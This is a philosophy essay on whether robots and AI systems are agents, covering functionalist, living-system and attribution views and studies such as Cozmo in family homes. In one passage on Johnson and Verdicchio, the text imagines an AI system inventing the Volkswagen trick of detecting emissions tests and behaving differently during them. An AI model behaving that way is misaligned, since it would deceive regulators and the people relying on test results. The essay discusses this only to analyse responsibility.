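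Even so, the argument about reasons does not follow, because where a state's content came from does not determine whose state it is. A child who learns from her parents that stoves burn, and then avoids one, acts on her own belief. The engineers may have made the robot wave to sell more robots. But when it waves, they may be asleep, and they don't know that a guest is looking the other way. The robot's own states can therefore explain why it waved just then, but the engineers' beliefs can't. Whether learning can give a robot states whose content nobody assigned is a separate question.

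### Beliefs and desires as functional states

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects. For example, seeing rain usually causes the belief that it is raining. This belief leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella, and a person who knows there is washing on the line to conclude that it is getting wet. If a robot has a state with the same kinds of causes and effects, functionalists say that the robot believes it is raining, whatever the robot is made of.

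Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of the most popular theories of belief requires feeling. In one example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, though having the belief does not feel like anything. Desire is a harder case, because some theories define it in terms of pleasure. But the popular account defines a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action, and someone can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Semler also counts Davidson among the philosophers who attribute beliefs based on patterns of behaviour. A robot could meet this criterion more easily than Davidson's requirement of language.

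Functionalists can even adopt the standard theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theory treats the capacity to act intentionally as a matter of having the right functional organisation. A functionalist can therefore accept Davidson's three conditions and say that the robot with a plan meets them. Most supporters of the theory add that the agent must really have internal states with the right content, and that it is not enough for talk of beliefs to help observers predict what it does. There is no generally accepted account of what gives a state its content, so these supporters can't easily show that the robot's states lack it.

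The two sides can agree that the recorded wave is not an action and that the planned wave comes much closer. They disagree about whether a state that functions as a belief is therefore a belief. Sceptics have not shown that it isn't, so the claim that robots only behave remains unproven for robots that plan. The standard theory may also describe only one kind of agency, in which case a robot with no beliefs or desires could still have weak functional agency. Only someone who thinks that all agency is intentional must reject this possibility.

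### The case against even basic agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks even the simplest kind of agency. They distinguish three kinds:

- Basic agency is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. A bacterium has it when it swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances.
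- Autonomous agency also requires an agent to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options and reflect critically on its values. A man trapped in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later does not have it.
- Moral agency is the capacity to guide one's behaviour by moral requirements, so that others can fairly blame one for violating them. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but not a moral agent.

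Formosa and colleagues argue that AI systems lack autonomy because training imposes values on them that they cannot critically revise, and compare them to people raised under oppression. They argue against basic agency mainly on the grounds that designers fix an AI system's objectives in advance and that the system does not adapt to new situations after training. To support the first claim, they cite the philosopher Pieter Vermaas, who regards robot gestures as results of design. They make the second claim about large language models such as ChatGPT, which they say rely on static data and cannot learn from experience in real time.

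The second premise is true of a model whose parameters no longer change, but not of machines in general. The matchbox machine Menace and the learning robot both keep adapting. Familiar may too, although a robot could learn a household's routines just by storing notes that an unchanging program consults. Failure to adapt is therefore an objection only to some robot designs.

The premise about objectives is true of more machines, but it excludes too much. Formosa and colleagues say that agents pursue self-defined objectives, yet a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal. They could reply that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive while a robot's activity serves someone else, but this reply belongs to the living-system view and has little to do with acting for reasons. Jeff Sebo, another speaker at the IVADO conference, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who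 are also shaped by their biology and upbringing. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether future machines could have basic agency without being conscious.

### An engineered history

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, also argue from the fact that people design robots, but their conclusion is about responsibility. They note that whenever a critic names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists can promise to build it into the next model. They therefore suppose that a future robot has every capacity that moral agency seems to need, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible for what it does, because of how it acquired these capacities.

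The argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new way of life. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

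In Mele's terms, Beth's new values are compelled because she cannot shed them and did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä say the same of a robot's basic objective. A robot needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, programmers write the function that determines the reward. The robot may acquire preferences that surprise them, but this function guides what it learns, and the robot cannot get rid of it. Its actions are therefore rooted in a compelled value, whether or not it learns.

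An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people in much the same way. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then has a crisis and becomes a peace activist. The son could shed his father's values, and they doubt that a robot could do the same. However, they also accept that compulsion need not come from another agent. Evolution could then compel people too, since hardly anyone can shed an aversion to pain. The argument is more persuasive if it depends on how much of its own motivation an agent can revise, but then a robot that could rewrite some of its objectives would be closer to a person. Hakli and Mäkelä present their conclusion cautiously, as support for a common intuition.

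Even if they are right, the robot may still be an agent. They note that most roboticists and many philosophers would credit robots with simple beliefs, desires and intentions, and a young child can act without being fit to be held responsible. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), considers whether humans and robots could form a "hybrid" agent and share responsibility. It argues that robots cannot be even partly responsible if they cannot be moral agents.

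### The Volkswagen software

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) also place responsibility with humans, and illustrate this with the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software turned on the pollution controls during a test and turned them off for ordinary driving, when emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

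Johnson and Verdicchio say that the software had causal agency, because it helped bring about the fraud, much as an alarm clock helps get someone out of bed. Only the people involved had intentional agency. The two kinds combine in what Johnson and Verdicchio call triadic agency, where users have a goal, designers create an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact does part of the work. By "users" they mean those who commission the artefact, in this case Volkswagen's top management and not the drivers.

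Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that an AI system replaces the engineers and invents the same trick. In their view, this system would still have only causal agency, so investigators would have to look at the people who built and commissioned it. Those people might have been negligent, for example by never telling the system to rule out illegal solutions. Johnson and Verdicchio see responsibility as a way to motivate people to behave well, and want to assign it where it can prevent harm.

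Johnson and Verdicchio deny that machines have intentions on the premise that intentions are not computational. They admit that they have no decisive evidence for this premise, and functionalists reject it. Johnson and Verdicchio's notion of causal agency also puts a robot that plans in the same class as an alarm clock. But their argument about responsibility works without the premise. Even if a robot had beliefs and desires, blaming it would be pointless unless the blame improved someone's conduct. Scolding a learning robot might improve its conduct, but that would be a form of training, and people would still be responsible for how they trained it.

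### Who answers for what a robot does

Nyholm argues that humans are responsible for robots because they supervise them as partners in a collaboration. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child with a gun carries out most of the robbery while the adult who planned it supervises. Both take part, but only the adult is responsible. To decide who is responsible for a robot, he would ask who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who understands roughly how it works. These can be different people. Nyholm regards the driver of an automated car as responsible if the driver supervises it and can take over, but the engineers as responsible if they monitor the car and keep updating it.

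The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that robots can be agents under supervision but denies that they collaborate with people. He thinks Nyholm's best chance of showing that they do is Bratman's theory of shared action. On this theory, two agents act together only if each intends that they do so, each intends to follow plans that fit the other's, and both know all this. A passenger in an automated car intends to use it to get home, and the car at most intends to reach the address, but neither has to intend that they make the journey together.

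Köhler concludes that people use robots as instruments, in the way that police officers use dogs. A breeder must train a police dog properly and warn its handler of any dangers, and the handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Robots' designers and owners have similar duties. A robot's unpredictability is no excuse, since sending out an armed robot without knowing what it will do is reckless. If everyone took proper care and the risk was low, Köhler regards any harm as an accident for which nobody is to blame. Nyholm allows that real gaps in responsibility could arise if humans lost control of a robot altogether.

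Köhler's account fits home robots better, because a family can send a robot to the door without sharing a plan with it. It also suggests that human responsibility depends very little on whether the robot is an agent. Suppose a dog and a machine with a random element each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander. Köhler sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine, although only the dog is an agent. A company therefore can't avoid blame by calling its robot an agent, and critics can hold the company responsible without denying that the robot has weak functional agency.

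### Consciousness and moral standing

A robot could be responsible for its own actions only if it were a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires consciousness, the capacity for experiences that feel like something. Formosa and colleagues describe a standard view that moral agents must be able to deliberate rationally and understand moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. Semler argues that an entity without consciousness could act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. The concept of equality, for example, does not obviously depend on any feeling, though other moral concepts are more closely linked to experience. Semler requires that information be available to the agent's memory and reasoning, but a machine could meet this condition without feeling anything.

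A being has moral standing if others can owe it something for its own sake. The bear has moral standing because it can suffer, although it is not a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine might be a limited kind of moral agent with no moral standing. Floridi and Sanders had dismissed this combination as "utterly unrealistic". Formosa and colleagues think it is possible because they believe only a conscious being can register that its interests are going well or badly, though they admit that this claim needs more defence.

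Weak functional agency does not settle whether a robot is a moral agent or whether it has moral standing. A robot can sense, pursue goals and adapt without understanding a moral reason, and these abilities are not evidence that anything feels good or bad to it. Some philosophers recommend treating robots well as a precaution if they behave like beings with moral standing, but a robot that adapts its visits to a family's mealtimes gives little reason for this precaution.

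### Copied habits

On the evening after the technician's work, the same internal states cause the same movements in the learning robot and the frozen robot. Either both robots come to the kitchen because they believe that the family eats at seven and want to be there, or these states are not beliefs and desires in either robot. Switching off learning therefore makes no difference to whether a robot acts that evening.

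The robots start to behave differently when the family begins eating at eight. People usually give up a belief once enough evidence counts against it, and functionalists can count this as part of a belief's function. The frozen robot cannot revise its record of when the family eats, so the record now looks more like a fixed habit than a belief. But the robot can still register that someone has moved a chair and go round the chair for a reason, if robots have reasons at all.

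The learning robot formed its habits by living with the family, while the technician installed them in the frozen robot, much as the brainwashers in Mele's story gave Ann's values to Beth. Hakli and Mäkelä would still deny that the learning robot is autonomous, as Ann is, because programmers wrote the objective that guided its learning and it cannot get rid of that objective. Their argument implies that neither robot is fit to be held responsible. But both arguably act for reasons, provided that states that function as beliefs and desires really are beliefs and desires.

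## The living-system view: only what maintains itself has goals of its own

On the living-system view, a robot may be flexible, and may even have states that work as beliefs, but the goals it pursues belong to someone else. A bacterium did not choose to survive any more than a home robot chose to greet guests, but the bacterium dies if it stops finding food. If the robot ignores a guest, it carries on as before, and only the people who wanted the greeting are worse off.

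### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from a description that they expect most people to accept: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from it, and treat them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary.
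- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively alters how it and its environment affect each other.
- Normativity: it does this according to a norm that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Gas in a container fails the first condition, because the container sets the gas's limits. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they serve no norm and are not actions.

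The second condition is the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues consider whether an agent is whatever supplies the energy for an interaction, but a gliding bird supplies very little and still steers. They also consider statistical measures of influence. These would barely distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, since gravity governs almost the whole descent in both cases. They settle on a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, *Q* the conditions under which they interact, and *p* the part of *Q* that the agent can alter. In simplified form:

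*change in S = F(S, E), given Q*

*change in E = G(S, E), given Q*

*change in p = H(S)*

The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but the third makes the relation one-sided. The diver's leg muscles (part of *S*) replace solid ground with free fall (a change in *p*). Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about which things to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables. Floridi and Sanders faced the same problem with the matchbox machine, whose beads could count as part of its state or part of its rule.

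### The bacterium and the companion robot

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions build and repair the membrane that holds them together, so it produces its own boundary. It swims by rotating its flagella (whip-like filaments) and adjusts how often they change direction. The sugar it reaches feeds the reactions that keep it alive, so swimming the wrong way is a failure by a standard that comes from its own organisation. The bacterium needs no concept of food, or even of space, and registers only whether the concentration rises or falls over time.

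A companion robot has a weaker claim to individuality. It has a casing and moves as one piece, but it may also depend on a charging dock and on a distant computer that recognises faces, and its makers, rather than anything in the robot, decide whether these are parts of it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually count a robot as a unit because its parts are fastened together and because the whole performs in a way that someone finds useful. They borrow from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an artefact, unlike an organism, has only the identity people give it.

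The robot does much better on asymmetry. It turns its head to see who has come in, and it can end an interaction by leaving the room. It may still fall short, because Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent as a whole to drive its behaviour, not a central controller inside it. They concede that animal reflexes raise a similar difficulty and leave it unresolved.

The robot fails most clearly on normativity. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that whether an artefact counts as broken depends on its specifications or on what its users want. The same very slow robot may disappoint a family with a toddler and suit a frail owner.

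The full definition of an agent is more exact. It requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated from the rest. The system's activity must also help to maintain some of those processes. A robot's motor does not decay when someone removes the camera, and a robot left in a cupboard for a month will start again once charged, whereas a cat's heart and lungs could not restart after a month of inactivity.

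Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* also notes that the three conditions do not refer to being alive. Metabolism is Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest example of processes that keep one another going, but they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might do the same. Their theory therefore excludes most existing robots, but a robot could in principle be an agent.

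### From needing something to having a goal

On the living-system view, a goal sets a standard by which things can go well or badly. The laws of physics supply no such standard, since they describe only what happens, and a planet cannot fail to follow its orbit. But some systems would fall apart unless they kept acting in certain ways, a condition Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness. The organisation of such a system determines what it should and should not do. An artefact that persists whatever it does has no such standard of its own, so any standard for judging it must come from the people who make or use it.

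Barandiaran and Egbert make this precise with a computer model of a very simple metabolism attached to a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients. They separate a viable region, where the system can persist, from a precarious region, where it tends to die unless its surroundings change. They use "normative field" for the change that would return the system to the viable region. The metabolism establishes this norm, and behaviour follows it if its effects correlate positively with that change, as when a cell short of sugar swims towards a higher concentration. A researcher can calculate both the norm and how well behaviour follows it without referring to anyone's desires. Because the model includes a precarious region, the system can fail for a while and still recover.

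The weak point is the step from needing something to having a goal. The model shows what the cell must do to continue, but not that the cell aims to continue. A flame also needs oxygen to keep burning. Defenders can answer that a cell builds and repairs the structures that sustain it, while a flame does not. That distinguishes a cell from a flame, but it doesn't explain why building one's own parts should turn a need into a goal.

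Some goals do not serve survival. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies. The philosopher Ruth Millikan can explain this case more easily, because she bases the norms for an organism's behaviour on what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. Barandiaran and Egbert reject that account because they want norms to depend on how a system is organised now, not on its history. But if a salmon's goal can come from its evolutionary history, it is harder to say why a robot's goal cannot come from its design history.

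Some critics doubt that even bacteria have goals in any special sense. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a gene-centred view in which organisms are automata and their apparent agency consists of routines that evolution has refined. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, argue that bacteria and computer programs alike merely follow rules, so the need to survive cannot give a bacterium meanings that a program must lack. They think that things matter to a system, in the sense that interests them, only if it recognises goals as its own. This is a good reason not to imagine that a bacterium cares about sugar, but the difference that Barandiaran and colleagues describe remains. They claimed that the processes inside a bacterium rebuild one another, which the processes in a computer do not, and they never claimed that a bacterium escapes physical law.

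### Checking a result and setting the standard

In 2026 several authors renewed the case against artificial agents. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) urges AI researchers to adopt ideas from enactivism, which holds that perception and thought arise through active engagement with the world. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The paper draws the most useful distinction of the group, between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system or from someone else.

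A program that learns from labelled photographs can't evaluate itself, since it needs people's labels to find out whether it was right. A control system that holds a robot's arm steady does evaluate itself, by continually comparing the arm's position with a target. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the system evaluates a whole course of action, including its delayed effects. Suppose a home robot receives a reward whenever someone smiles. It may learn to clear toys from the hall in the afternoon because people who come home to a tidy hall smile more. The robot has learned for itself that tidying brings reward, but an engineer decided to reward smiles. Rafiee and Sutton think that some newer methods, including those that reward learning progress, reduce this dependence on engineers but don't remove it.

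López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, similarly distinguish reaching a goal from generating one. People normally specify a machine's goal in advance, whereas an organism's most basic goal, to go on existing as a unit, arises from its own organisation. Even machines that learn, they say, normally do so within variables and goals that designers have set. They treat xenobots, robots made from living cells, as a borderline case because the cells may generate or reorganise some of the structures that link sensing to action.

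They also propose a rough measure, the Semantic Closure Index, of how far a system makes the parts that give its signals their effects. The receptor that links sugar to a bacterium's swimming is one such part. Each part receives a weight according to how much the system's viability depends on it:

*index = weight of the working parts that the system itself maintains ÷ weight of all such parts*

If a robot's sensors and circuits all come from a factory and only technicians repair them, the index is zero. A learning robot forms new links of its own, such as between the sound of a kettle and a trip to the kitchen. But these links would have almost no weight, because the robot does not need to keep anyone company at breakfast to continue operating.

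López-Díaz and Gershenson regard accounts like that of Barandiaran and colleagues as too permissive because a thermostat or a hurricane can also return to a stable state. This is a little unfair to the 2009 definition, which a thermostat fails because its parts do not keep one another in existence. Their own theory also requires an agent to anticipate, which means adjusting its behaviour to possible futures using internal structures that it produces and revises itself. A cell that only recovers from disturbances would have a goal but would not be an agent. Many robots anticipate better than any cell, but they do so with equipment that people built.

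### "Tin-can robotics"

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make the harshest of the 2026 criticisms in *From Maps to Metabolism*, which renews an attack on what they had earlier called "tin-can robotics". They reject the hope that a robot will acquire real agency or understanding if engineers give it enough sensors, behaviours and capacity to adapt. They call such a robot's body weakly embodied because engineers make its materials, sensors and controller separately and then connect them. A strongly embodied system's own metabolism would produce and sustain all of these. They argue that hunger and pain matter to an animal because it can die, while a robot has no interest in its own continued existence.

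As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto cite a mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues had controlled with living rat neurons. The neurons grew on an array of electrodes, received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no sign of independent agency, and conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. The experiment cannot establish this, because the cultured neurons also lacked the structure of a brain and the experience of a rat, which could also explain the result.

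Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with consciousness, and they move quickly between having something at stake, understanding and having experiences, which need separate arguments. A bacterium has something at stake in their sense, yet few people would conclude that it understands anything. Their point about engineers assembling a robot from separate parts is stronger, and it holds even if consciousness has nothing to do with agency. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, make the same division without relying on experience. They call systems that give an impression of agency "agentic" and self-producing systems "agential", and they think only organisms are currently agential.

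### Whether machines already qualify

Longin argues that artificial systems already meet all three of the 2009 conditions. They are individuals because their hardware or software sets them apart, and because a program that interacts with an environment must be able to distinguish itself from it. They meet the asymmetry condition because they use computational resources to act. They meet the normativity condition "trivially", because programmers gave each of them a goal, such as reducing errors or increasing a reward.

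Longin's case for asymmetry is plausible, although it relies on the energy-based reading that Barandiaran and colleagues rejected. His case for normativity fails because he himself summarises the condition as the system generating its own norms, and a goal that programmers supply is the opposite of this. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. Longin's argument about individuality has a similar gap, since engineers draw the boundary that the program then uses. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a software agent whose lasting identity is a cryptographic key, but accepts that the agent does not sustain itself, because its operator provides everything it consumes.

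Other researchers accept the conditions, or similar ones, and try to build machines that meet them. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a range of opinion about whether this is possible. Strict enactivists tie autonomy to metabolism, while more permissive ones accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. The paper adds that, whichever side is right, engineers have practical reasons, such as greater robustness, to make machines regulate their internal condition.

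Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, had already proposed robots based on homeostatic adaptation in 2003. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as body temperature, within limits. Barandiaran and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that a robot's behaviour might maintain its habits, much as an animal's behaviour maintains its body. For example, a robot's evening round of the house could strengthen the connections that produce it, while disuse would weaken them. The habit would then last only as long as the robot kept performing it. If the robot also protected the habit by clearing obstacles from its route, it would come closer to having a norm of its own, although it would not need to maintain its metal parts.

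In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed soft robots that can be damaged and must regulate their own condition, and so would have something to lose. Being breakable isn't enough to give a robot goals, since a vase can break too and nobody thinks it has goals. If an engineer instructs a soft robot to avoid tears in its skin, protecting the skin is just another assigned task. The case that the robot has goals of its own would be more convincing if it used its skin to find what it needed to repair the skin, because its activity would then help to maintain the robot itself.

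### Whether a low battery matters to the robot

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but mention battery level, intact hardware and learned skill as candidates. Battery level is the most familiar of these. A home robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20% seems to be looking after itself, as an animal does when it looks for food.

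An engineer could reverse the rule so that the robot ran its battery flat every night. The robot would meet its new target when it stopped in the hall, and once someone put it on the charger in the morning, it would carry on as before. A bacterium with a mutation that made it swim away from sugar would starve, and it would not have succeeded at a new goal. The robot's electricity turns its wheels but repairs nothing, whereas the bacterium uses energy from sugar to rebuild its body.

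It matters less that an engineer chose the 20% figure, since people don't choose the blood-sugar level at which they become hungry either. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the system if it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole. A simple battery alarm fits that description, but some reflexes might too. A better reason for calling the battery level an assigned target is that keeping it high does not maintain the robot but only keeps it available for use.

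A different design would make the answer less clear. Suppose the robot stores everything it has learned in memory that a flat battery would erase. If Skillicorn and colleagues are right that a wiped robot restarts as a new individual, charging preserves this particular robot. Its memory of where the charger is helps it get power, and the power preserves the memory. This is a small version of the mutual dependence that the 2009 definition requires, and the robot starts to look as if it has its own stake in its battery level. But the robot doesn't make its memory chips or motors, so the mutual dependence leaves out most of what it needs.

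### Two robots with nothing to lose

On the living-system view, neither the learning robot nor the frozen robot is an agent in its ordinary form. Neither makes or repairs its own parts, and both would still have their habits after a flat battery was recharged. The frozen robot's mistake about dinner does it no harm, and the learning robot does not benefit from correcting the same mistake. The learning robot does not even preserve its habits, since it replaces them when the evidence changes.

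If both robots had the memory that needs constant power, each could lose what the first robot had learned about the house, so each would have some reason to reach the charger. If the family moved the charger to another room, the learning robot would remember the new place, while the frozen robot would have to search for it every time. Learning would therefore make the first robot better at preserving itself, but the frozen robot would still have a stake in keeping its power.

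The living-system view gives a good reason to deny that ordinary home robots have goals of their own. It gives a weaker reason to deny that they are agents at all, because the working definition of weak functional agency requires a system to regulate its behaviour towards goals, but not that those goals be its own. Someone can accept that the family and the engineers set every standard by which the learning robot succeeds or fails, and still say that the robot itself steers round the chair to reach the kitchen.

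## The attribution view: agency is assigned by observers or in interaction

The people around a home robot decide what counts as success for it. Some philosophers and social scientists think people also make a robot an agent by how they treat or describe it.

The attribution view covers four claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a system is an agent if people can predict what it does by treating it as one. The second is that people treat robots as they treat puppets and characters in plays. The third is that people and robots produce agency together as they interact. The fourth is that some machines call for treatment somewhere between how people treat tools and how they treat one another. The claims differ most on whether a robot could fail to be an agent even if everyone around it thinks it is one.

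### Predicting a robot from its beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, which for a home robot would mean calculating voltages and friction. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the robot works as its makers intended, and so predicts that it will go to its charger when its battery falls below 20%. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the robot as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If they assume that it wants to join the family at dinner and believes that dinner is at seven, they will predict that it will set off shortly before seven and go through the living room if a chair blocks the hall.

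People can describe anything in this way, and could even say that a rock wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the intentional stance must capture a real pattern that simpler descriptions miss. A log of the home robot's position, taken once a second for 30 days, has 2,592,000 entries. Someone who knows what the robot wants and where it expects to find people can replace much of that log with a few sentences. The rock's log repeats one position, and "it stays put" summarizes that log in fewer words than any description of the rock's desires.

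By this standard, a whole family can be wrong to treat their robot as an agent. Suppose the robot has only the recorded wave, but they think it is trying to get a guest's attention. They will expect it not to wave at a guest who is already looking at it, but it will wave anyway. The mistake is harder to detect when a hidden operator controls the robot. Customers could predict Snackbot's conversation quite well by treating the robot as an agent, but only while someone was operating it.

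In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He wrote that this definition does not imply that the system really has them. Some readers take him to mean that beliefs are just a tool for calculation. Even on that reading, whether the tool works depends on the robot, and observers cannot make it work by agreeing to use it.

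### A toast from a robot with no arms

People greet robots, show them things and feel sorry for them even though they know that robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by proposing that people treat a robot as a depiction of an agent, like a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They distinguish three layers in any depiction. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a portrayal of a man (which includes the marble's shape but not the pigeon droppings on it), and a guide to imagining the biblical David. Honda's humanoid Asimo is likewise a machine of metal and plastic, a moving figure, and a character who kicks a ball.

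People switch between these layers quickly. Clark and Fischer describe a serving robot called Smooth, which brings water to three Danish adults and says "Cheers!" in English. One of them, Beth, lifts her glass and answers "Cheers", although Smooth has no arms to lift one. A moment later she tilts her head towards her companions and speaks to them in Danish, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest. In Clark and Fischer's terms, she engaged with the character and then ignored it.

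Clark and Fischer use the same idea to explain some odd answers that Kahn and colleagues collected in 2012. Ninety children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spent 15 minutes with a humanoid called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it, so at least about half must have said both. They suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the question about feelings and the machine in the question about selling. But 38% would not say whether Robovie was a living being, and some described it as in between. Some critics think people put robots in a category of their own, and these answers fit that idea at least as well. Other critics see no need for a special way of thinking about depictions, because people behave similarly where nothing is being depicted.

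Not everyone responds socially to a robot. When a robot greeted people, 97% of Robovie's young visitors greeted it back, as did 78% of the people Smooth approached in a concert hall lobby, but only 40% of those who met a talking robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. The robots and settings differed too much for a direct comparison, but the figures are evidence against the older theory that people respond socially to machines automatically.

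Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that people think of robots as depictions, and sometimes that robots are mere depictions. Greetings and toasts are evidence for the first claim. They cannot establish the second, because something can depict an agent and also be one. Laurence Olivier was an agent while he played Hamlet, but Kermit the Frog is not one, because a puppeteer decides when he nods. Clark and Fischer say that designers and owners ultimately control robots too, and that a robot's controls are merely better hidden. But when a chair is in a robot's way, no designer or owner decides that the robot should turn left.

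If people are only pretending that the robot is an agent, they have no belief about it that could be false. Whether the robot is an agent is a separate question, and someone who took the pretence literally could answer it wrongly.

### One minute with Cozmo

In *When a Robot Comes to Life*, Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022) studied what people do with a robot at home instead of asking them what they think of it. They lent Cozmo, a toy robot, to six families in Sweden for one to two weeks and collected video recordings. Cozmo is palm-sized, with wheels, forklift arms and animated eyes on a screen. It can recognise faces and say names, but it cannot understand speech, and people start its activities from a phone app.

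Pelikan and colleagues use conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe speech, gaze and movement in detail and work out how people understood each action from what they did next. If a man closes one eye and his friend grins back, the friend has treated this as a wink, though the man can still object that it was a twitch. Pelikan and colleagues do not try to discover what anyone privately intended. For them, agency is a capacity to produce actions that fit the situation, and it exists only where the people involved recognise it.

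Pelikan and colleagues analyse one minute in which Oskar, a boy in his early teens, shows Cozmo to his older sister Selma and her boyfriend Niklas. The app has just registered Niklas's face. Niklas is looking at the phone and calling the robot "it" when Cozmo rolls towards him and says his name. He turns to the robot, answers "yeah, hello", and goes back to the phone. Pelikan and colleagues call this "autonomous" agency, and it lasts for one greeting and one reply. They put the word in quotation marks because people had programmed the robot and switched it on.

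Next, Oskar laughs as he types in a name for Selma. She asks what he wrote, and he tells her to look into Cozmo's eyes. The robot scans her face and says "Se-ma". Brother and sister laugh, and Oskar adds that it sounds like *senap*, the Swedish word for mustard. This is hybrid agency, since Oskar set up the prank but could not fully control how the robot carried it out. Selma looks at the phone, her brother and Cozmo, and so treats the joke as the work of both Oskar and the robot.

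Cozmo then raises its arms, and Selma holds out her fist for it to bump, but nothing happens. She tries again, asking "how do you do it", and Oskar says that Cozmo doesn't want to. Selma protests that she does want to. Oskar's remark treats the robot's inaction as a refusal, and Pelikan and colleagues call this ascribed agency. Cozmo's sound designer told them that the robot is designed to make mistakes so that its real failures blend in.

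Finally, Niklas covers and uncovers Cozmo's eyes with his finger to see whether the robot will react. Cozmo has potential agency at this point, because Niklas is testing what it can do. When Selma notices "the little camera" below the eyes, Cozmo becomes an object to inspect, which Pelikan and colleagues call non-agency.

One minute with one family doesn't show how common this is, but it is good evidence that people's treatment of a robot can change within seconds. If agency consists in this treatment, Cozmo repeatedly gained and lost it while its basic capacities stayed the same. Pelikan and colleagues accept this, and note that people can also temporarily stop being agents, for example in surgery, where draping helps staff to focus on the body. But this comparison helps their critics more, because a patient who is awake under local anaesthetic is still an agent while the surgeon attends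 only to her knee, and can still decide to move her leg.

On the interactional account, once Niklas has answered the greeting and nobody has challenged it, no further fact could show that Cozmo was not an agent in that exchange. Niklas's private opinion of the robot could still be false. Pelikan and colleagues stress that people can treat a robot as an agent without believing that it is anything like a living being. Their account therefore describes the robot's standing in a conversation more convincingly than it describes what the robot is.

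### Agency and accountability

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle use a similar approach to criticise computer science. They argue that AI researchers wrongly treat agency as a property that an individual system has to a greater or lesser degree. Timaite and Castelle see it as a status that arises between people, or between people and machines, and can vary with the observer. They mention an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

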